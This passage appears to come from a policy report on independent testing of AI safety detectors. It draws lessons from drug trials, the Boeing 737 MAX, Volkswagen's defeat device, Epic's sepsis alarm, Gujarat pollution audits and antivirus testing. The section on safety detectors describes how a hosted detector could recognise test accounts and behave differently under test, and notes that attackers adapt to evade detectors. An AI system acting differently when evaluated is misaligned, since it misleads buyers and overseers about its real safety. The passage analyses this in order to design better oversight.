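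If the FDA had required outside testing in March, laboratories would probably have had very few tests, because the agency granted most of its first dozen authorisations in the two weeks before it changed the policy. An independent panel also needs blood from people who have recovered, and few people had recovered by then. But the FDA could have set a deadline for outside data from the start. Similarly, a regulator could allow a safety detector for a new kind of attack to be used at once, on condition that the developer submits it for independent testing within a few weeks.

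### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to look for weapons on people as they walk through. No American authority had to approve it before schools bought it, and more than 800 schools had it by 2024. The Federal Trade Commission sued Evolv over its advertising in November 2024, five months before bringing its case against Workado. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, be more accurate and faster than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

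The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's Express scanner at a stadium in Ohio in 2021. Its public report, from March 2022, gave Express an average score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv described this as validation by a "fully independent third party".

IPVM, a firm that researches security products, obtained a longer, less flattering private version through a public records request and shared it with the BBC. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that Express missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs and scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting them. NBC Chicago gives the detection rate as 58%, although IPVM puts it at 53%. With so few attempts, the true detection rate for those knives could be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, but even 76% is far from "all weapons". IPVM also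 reports that the scanner was on one of its highest sensitivity settings at the time.

A school worried about knives needed the separate scores, but the public report concealed this result by averaging. It combined eight assessments of metal detection into a single score of 2.7. If that was a simple average and the knives scored 1.3, the other seven averaged 2.9. The knife result counted for even less in the overall score of 2.84, which gave the same weight to minor features, such as whether a tablet displayed an icon when it lost its connection.

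Evolv had a large part in producing NCS4's report. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes emails in which the company drafted the test criteria, and at least 14 versions of the report that contain the company's changes. An Evolv employee deleted the statement that "knives were not consistently detected". Another edit changed "will" to "may" in a warning that umbrellas and similar objects will cause false alerts.

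NCS4 disputes that Evolv edited the report. It says it used tracked changes only to collect feedback, didn't alter individual ratings, and had the evaluators approve every change to their comments. It also says that such an exercise records observations and doesn't validate a product, which is a fair warning to readers but contradicts how Evolv advertised the result. Evolv says it never asked for changes to the scores, but IPVM found an email in which the company's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the scanner's audible alert. NCS4 kept the score, so Evolv didn't control everything in the report.

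Evolv defended the shorter version by arguing that full results would show attackers how to get past the scanner. It offered customers the private report under a confidentiality agreement. That risk may justify hiding which knives got through, but the BBC reported the 42% without naming them. The evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers". For airport screening equipment, a government laboratory checks the secret results against a standard before anyone relies on them, but Evolv's customers had no such protection if they saw only the public report.

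In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv Express scanner at a school and stabbed another student with it. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. At that rate, a school would have to search half of its unarmed students. The FTC alleges in its complaint that no single setting let the scanner both detect weapons and ignore harmless items, as Evolv had promised, though each promise may have been roughly true at some setting.

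The complaint also alleged that Evolv hid its role in designing the test for the NCS4 report and in removing negative findings, as well as its sponsorship of lunches at NCS4's conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), forbids claims about detection, false alarms or test results unless Evolv already has reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have gathered and assessed that evidence objectively, but they don't have to be independent of Evolv, so the order doesn't require the kind of test that airport scanners have to pass.

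Evolv also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The offer excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because those schools had already seen how the scanners performed. A trial that long would reveal false alarms, but it would reveal missed knives only if the school tested with knives. Evolv paid no fine, and it estimated that the offer could affect about 237 scanners, or 4% of those in use.

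Evolv said that it disagreed with the allegations and that the case concerned "past marketing language", in a reply published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). It also said the FTC hadn't challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The order does let Evolv keep selling the scanner. But Ferguson's summary includes the allegation that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, which challenges how well the scanner works as well as how it was advertised.

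Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reported in 2024 that Evolv had also changed its statements about testing by the British government. Evolv now lists evaluations by the TSA, a DHS laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance, as well as one it commissioned from Metrix NDT. It releases the DHS and Safe Skies reports only to authorised readers. These tests may be much better than the one in Ohio, but a parent can't tell from the list which version of the scanner each laboratory tested, what standard it applied or whether the scanner passed.

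## Industries where the maker runs the tests

Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and aircraft manufacturers' employees approve much of the design work on a new airliner. Carmakers measured exhaust gases in laboratories, often their own, and the maker of a widely used hospital alarm tested it itself. In all four industries, outsiders relied on the maker's results, as buyers of safety detectors do. The industries differ in how much of those results a regulator sees and whether anyone measures the product again once it is in use.

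### Drug trials that the regulator knows about in advance

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) explains how this prevents the company from choosing its best results afterwards. The trial's protocol fixes in advance which outcome counts and how the company will analyse it. After the trial, the company submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis.

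None of this obliged companies to publish the same results in the journals that doctors read. Turner and his co-authors could therefore compare two accounts of the same evidence, for 74 trials that tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
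|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of all 74 trials (51%) as positive.

The published trials also made the drugs look stronger. The usual measure is effect size, the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. Using the FDA's results for only the trials that appeared in journals gives 0.37, so roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from missing trials and 0.04 from trials whose published version differed from the FDA's. In all 11 trials that were positive only in the published version, the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and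 two put a more favourable one ahead of it.

A reader with only a list of trials could therefore have found just over half of the inflation, and would have needed the protocols as well to find the rest.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's complete data, so selective publication exaggerated a real effect.

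#### Whether public registration helped

Medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that had been entered in a public registry beforehand, and a 2007 law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same title, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the 30 trials of these drugs, 15 were positive, and companies published all of them faithfully. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in line with the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs, counted the same way. Effect size inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

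The list of trials in the update allows a rough check on whether registration leads to publication. Eight of the trials that weren't positive have a number in a public registry, and all eight were published, although two appeared only in a joint article that used a more favourable analysis. Seven have no registry number, and six of those were never published. Registration may not explain the difference, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and the trials without a number may date from before registration was usual. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

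Enforcement has also been weak. By their account, the US government has left more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law uncollected.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* pools trials of older and newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 52 of the trials negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive, and five more had abstracts that presented the drug as effective. Someone who read only the abstracts could therefore recognise just ten of the 52 trials as failures.

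### Aircraft checked by the maker's own employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new type of airliner in the United States, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check all the design work. It therefore authorises employees of the manufacturer to decide on its behalf whether parts of the design meet the rules. More than a thousand Boeing employees had this role. Boeing paid them and managed their careers, while a much smaller FAA office supervised their work and kept some decisions for itself.

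There are good arguments for this system. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on them. But the system depends on the manufacturer giving the FAA the information it needs to decide which questions to handle itself.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both accidents a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when it seems to be pointing too high. MCAS read one sensor at a time, and it could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

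Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the tail surface by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and that its staff didn't know enough about the function to judge it as a whole. Some FAA employees knew of the change, but Boeing's written assessments of the danger of a failure didn't fully reflect it.

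Other information stayed inside Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety case that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Business Jet Traveler lists faulty assumptions about response times among the committee's main findings.

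Boeing later admitted, in a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group had removed MCAS from its training report without knowing that the software now worked at low speed. (A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.)

The reviews disagreed on whether delegation itself was at fault. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, which also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. An advisory committee appointed by the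 Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA and Boeing had followed it. Both views can be right, because a system can work well for most parts of an aircraft and still fail for one whose danger the manufacturer has underestimated.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with their work. For new safety-critical features, the FAA must examine the manufacturer's assumptions, including those about pilots, before it can delegate the rest of the review.

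The Act also set up an expert panel to look at how manufacturers treat these employees. In February 2024 the panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs.

### Cars that recognised the test

Official exhaust tests used to take place only in a laboratory, where the car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. In the United States, manufacturers ran most of these tests themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated a sample. In Europe, a testing company or national authority had to supervise, but the test often took place at the manufacturer's own site. Because the sequence is fixed, anybody can repeat the test and compare two cars fairly, but the manufacturer also knows in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

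In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions-measuring equipment into three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work, expecting the American versions of the cars to be clean and hoping to use them as an example for Europe. The two Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and the other about 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

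These measurements didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Cars usually emit more on the road than on rollers, because drivers accelerate harder and climb hills. The BMW made that explanation less likely, but three cars are a very small sample. Volkswagen told the regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the results, and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still exceeded the limit and kept asking why. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars' software recognised the official test.

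According to the EPA, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a test on rollers, for example, the wheels turn but nobody steers. The engine ran with its emission controls fully active during a test, and otherwise emitted up to 40 times the limit. The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

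Repeating the laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because the cars really did produce those results there. The outsiders succeeded because they measured the same cars under conditions the software didn't recognise, and because regulators could demand an explanation and withhold approval of the next year's models.

The European Union was already preparing a road test before the scandal, and it tightened the rules afterwards. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass an emissions test of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, measured with portable equipment. The requirement has applied to every new car since September 2019. Regulators set higher limits for the road test than for the laboratory test because it is harder to pass and the portable equipment has some measurement error. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On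 the road, they could at first emit 2.1 times that amount, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams.

A manufacturer could still design a car to perform well only on approved test drives, so authorities must also test cars that customers have been driving. Accredited independent laboratories are allowed to test these cars too. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to run its own checks and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per car.

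### A hospital alarm tested by its developer

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, added an alarm that uses that data to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. The alarm is built much like a safety detector. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the threshold above which the alarm alerts staff.

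Epic measured the alarm's accuracy itself and gave customers an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by June 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the counts were:

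| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The alarm missed 67% of the cases and went off for 18% of all stays, and about 12% of its alerts were right.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but the main finding was the drop in AUROC to 0.63, which no choice of threshold can explain. A higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of cases. The hospital had already been using this threshold, which was within the range Epic recommended.

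In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also said that the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom the staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had reported the same 183 patients as a sign of weakness. These patients had sepsis, didn't receive antibiotics in time and set off the alarm, and they made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Fierce Healthcare quotes the researchers as writing that the alarm identified "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", which a reader could take to mean 7% of the cases that doctors had missed, a different and much harsher figure. With 6,971 alerts, the staff would have had to respond to about 38 for each of the 183 patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and how often it changes the outcome, and neither side measured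 these.

Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. Customers could see the formula and its inputs in their own systems and read the accuracy figures on a customer website. Hospitals therefore had more access than most buyers of a hosted safety detector, but researchers elsewhere and patients couldn't see the figures.

#### Why both sets of figures could be right

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. He explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital bills and dated it to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities apply. In Singh's view, Epic's model predicts the sepsis cases that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them.

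In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They calculated the alarm's accuracy three times for 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of the later scores and keeping the threshold at 6.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient leaves | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
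| Scores before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that and before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The likely reason is that the model's inputs include antibiotic orders and similar data, which reflect what the doctors already suspect. A score that rises after the doctor orders antibiotics improves the AUROC but can't help the patient. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the right answer leaks into the input.

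The last row is a hard test for any model, because doctors often order tests early, when the record contains little data. Some of those orders were also unrelated to suspected sepsis. But a warning is most useful in this period, and a hospital that bought the alarm because of a figure like the one in the first row would have been disappointed.

Michigan's results weren't typical of every hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that Epic's sepsis alarm did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests of the alarm's first version. The highest score matches the best figure that Epic had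 reported.

#### The revised alarm

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022. It had started work on the revision in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. That was four months before the critical study came out, so the published criticism can't have prompted the revision. Epic switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, citing internal documents, adds that Epic made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and began recommending training it on each hospital's own data before use. These changes addressed most of what the critics had found.

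In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. The researchers cite a video call with two Epic employees for that range, which shows that the figures were still hard for outsiders to look up. For their own test, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

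| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the outside results matched or exceeded most of the developer's claims. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before the doctors had reacted.

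The thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUROC. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Every site had first trained the alarm on its own patients, so the study doesn't show how the developer's version performs without local training.

The last row of the table reflects a recommendation from Epic. The model isn't reliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, the alarm caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Leaving out the early cases is defensible, because nobody could have warned the doctors much earlier, but a hospital that reads only the 60% figure will expect too much of the alarm.

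Wong and colleagues also point out that using an alarm can affect its own measured accuracy. Their definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt the doctor to order them, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. The share of patients with sepsis stayed the same after the hospitals installed the new version, so the effect was probably small. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

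### What carries over to safety detectors

Registration could stop developers from reporting only the best of $k$ results, but it would have to work differently for detectors than for drugs. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of about 440 patients, and nobody can run a trial that size secretly before deciding whether to register it. A detector's developer could secretly run a test in minutes. A registry for detectors can therefore prevent selective reporting only if developers register before they have the test prompts. The developer would first file the version, threshold, labelling policy and main metric, and a tester would then release the prompts or run the detector on them.

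The 11 antidepressant trials whose results became positive when published show why a registration has to include the metric and the policy. Otherwise, a developer could register a test and still improve the reported result by choosing between F1 and AUROC afterward, or by counting "controversial" verdicts whichever way helped.

An outsider with access to the complete file could see results like those from Boeing's simulator session, which no public test would have revealed. For a detector, the file would contain every evaluation run, including abandoned ones, with the version and threshold for each. Boeing's case suggests two further rules. The developer must disclose changes made after the safety analysis, such as a new threshold or new training data. It should also state its assumptions about people, such as how quickly reviewers will deal with flags, because the detector won't protect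 anyone if reviewers can't keep up.

The FDA and the FAA get the maker's test files because a drug or an airliner can't be sold without their approval. Most safety detectors need no such approval. A large customer could demand the files in its contract, but a small one probably couldn't.

A hosted detector's developer could, in principle, do what Volkswagen did and make its product behave differently under test, since it can recognise a well-known public test set or a university laboratory's account. A tester could check for this cheaply and without warning by sending the same 500 prompts through a known research account and through an ordinary customer account that somebody else had opened. If both accounts use the same version of the detector, the scores should agree almost exactly. The developer would have to explain any larger difference, though it wouldn't prove bad intent, because companies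 often try out a new version on some customers first.

Regulators could also borrow Europe's tolerance factor. A developer that publishes a false-alarm rate of 1% might have to stay below 2% on customers' traffic. A similar limit for detection rates would be much harder to enforce, because a tester would have to send harmful prompts to a live service and might lose its account.

Frequent updates make all of this harder. The active ingredient of an antidepressant is the same today as in the trials from the 1990s, and Epic took about eighteen months to replace its alarm. A developer may retrain a detector several times in eighteen months. But testing a detector is far quicker than testing a drug, so a registry could require the developer to repeat its registered tests on each new version.

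Attackers change their methods to evade AI safety detectors. These industries have no close equivalent, since neither nitrogen oxides nor sepsis adapts to avoid being caught. A registered detection rate would therefore need a date and regular retests with new attacks. False-alarm rates should stay accurate for longer, because ordinary users have no reason to adapt.

The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a harder problem. European regulators can state an exhaust limit in milligrams per kilometre, and antidepressant researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance. Sepsis is a better comparison. Experts have used several definitions of it, which is partly why two competent teams reached very different figures for the same alarm. Epic and its critics could eventually settle on a consensus definition, but companies that deploy safety detectors want different things blocked. A registry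 can therefore fix the policy for one test but can't make two developers' figures comparable. Each operator would have to test the detector on its own cases before setting a threshold, as the four health systems did. The hospitals' task was easier because they could identify most of their sepsis patients from the records afterwards.

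## Who chooses and pays the tester

Few buyers of a safety detector can test it as thoroughly as those four health systems tested their sepsis alarm, so most have to rely on a tester that somebody else has chosen and paid. Even a tester that is separate from the developer can have good reasons to please it. For example, a university centre tested Evolv's weapons scanner, but according to IPVM, Evolv drafted the test criteria.

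The best evidence on what makes outside testers honest comes from pollution control in India. Four economists changed how auditors were chosen and paid, then had other engineers repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required audit teams to have technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state's pollution control board could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports.

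Judging by their prices, many auditors seemed not to be doing the work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with the board on 473 plants. They drew lots to move about half of the plants to a reformed system for two years, and the rest kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

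- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

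Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took measurements at plants in the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. For particles in chimney smoke, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% as just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

The published estimates for all eight pollutants give these figures:

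| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

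Part of the gap in the old system may reflect a real difference in emissions, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, whereas the engineers came without warning. But plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, so advance notice can't explain why the gap was so much smaller there.

Several audit firms worked under the original and reformed rules at the same time, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed rules, which suggests that the reform did not work only by attracting more honest auditors. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant.

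#### The effect on emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, reports the reduction as 28%.

This result is less secure than the fall in false reports because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations. The reduction was clearest in water pollution, while air pollution hardly changed.

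The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. The board's pattern of penalties probably explains why. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports changed what plants did only where the board was likely to act on them. Similarly, reporting a safety detector's error rate honestly would not change what developers do if no buyer or regulator ever rejected a detector because of it.

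#### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got all of the reforms, so the experiment measured their combined effect but not the effect of each one. Testing each reform separately would have required many more plants.

Of the reforms, the accuracy bonus has the best evidence of its own effect, because it started a year after the others. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonus began. If plants were getting cleaner, as the later measurements suggest, the sudden rise in reported pollution most likely means auditors became more truthful. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so anything else that changed only for these plants at the same time could also explain the jump.

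The evidence for the repeat measurements is weaker. Auditors in the old system reported more accurately after engineers had visited one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check them too. There is no separate evidence for random assignment or the common pool. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a law would work if it only took the choice of tester away from developers.

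Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor on a fixed fee can keep the money and invent the numbers, or take a second payment from the plant. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor get work, even with occasional checks. This reasoning is sound, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who do the checks might begin to collude with the auditors.

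The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though the cost figure includes only part of what plants spent on reducing pollution. In 2015 Gujarat introduced random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price.

Repeat measurements would work even better for safety detectors than for plant emissions. A plant's emissions can change in the ten days before the engineers arrive, but a fixed version of a detector should give nearly the same scores every time. If a second laboratory ran the same prompts and got different error rates, one of them must have made a mistake or used different settings. Rerunning the prompts is also cheap enough that a second laboratory could check every test instead of one in five.

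### Antivirus products set up for the test

Antivirus software is the closest precedent among software products. It classifies files as harmful or harmless, its makers update it constantly, and attackers adapt to it. Independent laboratories have tested it since the early 1990s, so the industry has had time to discover most of the ways such tests go wrong.

In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, three leading antivirus-testing laboratories, issued a joint statement about the Chinese company Qihoo 360. Its product contained several detection engines, including one licensed from its competitor Bitdefender and one of its own, called QVM. Every copy that Qihoo had submitted for testing had the Bitdefender engine switched on and QVM switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, ordinary users in Qihoo's main markets got the product with Bitdefender off and QVM on. According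 to the laboratories' data, the users' settings gave considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. The laboratories withdrew all the certificates and rankings they had given Qihoo that year.

Qihoo denied sending the laboratories a different version of its software and stopped taking part in their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The denial and the accusation could both be literally true, because the laboratories may have received the same program with different default settings. Users could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people never change the defaults, so laboratories normally test with them.

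Qihoo had accused two competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of similar tricks. The laboratories found markers with the names of test laboratories in both companies' products, but no evidence that these gave either product a significant advantage. AV-TEST then checked its speed tests and found that one company's product recognized certain files and programs by name and skipped them. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported that Tencent's product performed much worse once testers renamed their tools. Skipping files by name can also create a security hole, since an attacker could use the same names.

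Qihoo controlled what the laboratories tested, so it didn't need to influence their staff, and nobody had bribed the laboratories. Some of the specially configured copies were on pages that appeared to be public, so downloading the product from the company's website wouldn't always have avoided them. A tester has to get the product the way an ordinary customer does and check that its settings match the ones customers get.

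### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

A tester that buys the product itself can still lose access to it if the developer objects. In 2016 CrowdStrike, a security company, hired the testing firm NSS Labs for a private test of its Falcon product. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the methods, which it said had classed legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, so it declined to take part in a public test and forbade NSS Labs to use its software. NSS Labs got the software through a reseller anyway. When CrowdStrike found out, it cut off access before the test was complete.

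On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results for its product Falcon. The court refused on 13 February, and NSS Labs published the results the next day. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reports that the judge did not accept that NSS Labs had broken a contract, and thought testing the product from the outside would not expose trade secrets. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017), Falcon scored 74.17%, while three similar products scored above 99%. NSS Labs acknowledged at the time that Falcon's rating might have been different if the test had been completed.

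Two years later, NSS Labs withdrew the result. It apologised and admitted that it hadn't properly configured Falcon with its prevention features on. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that the retraction was part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell how far the evidence persuaded NSS Labs and how far it wanted to end an expensive lawsuit. But the fault it named is specific, and Falcon would block less with its prevention features off.

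CrowdStrike was probably right about the test, but preventing publication would still have been a poor remedy. If courts routinely granted such requests, developers could also block accurate results. The test was incomplete partly because CrowdStrike cut off access. A better procedure would have let CrowdStrike check the settings beforehand without letting it decide whether the test took place.

### A testing standard that vendors helped to write

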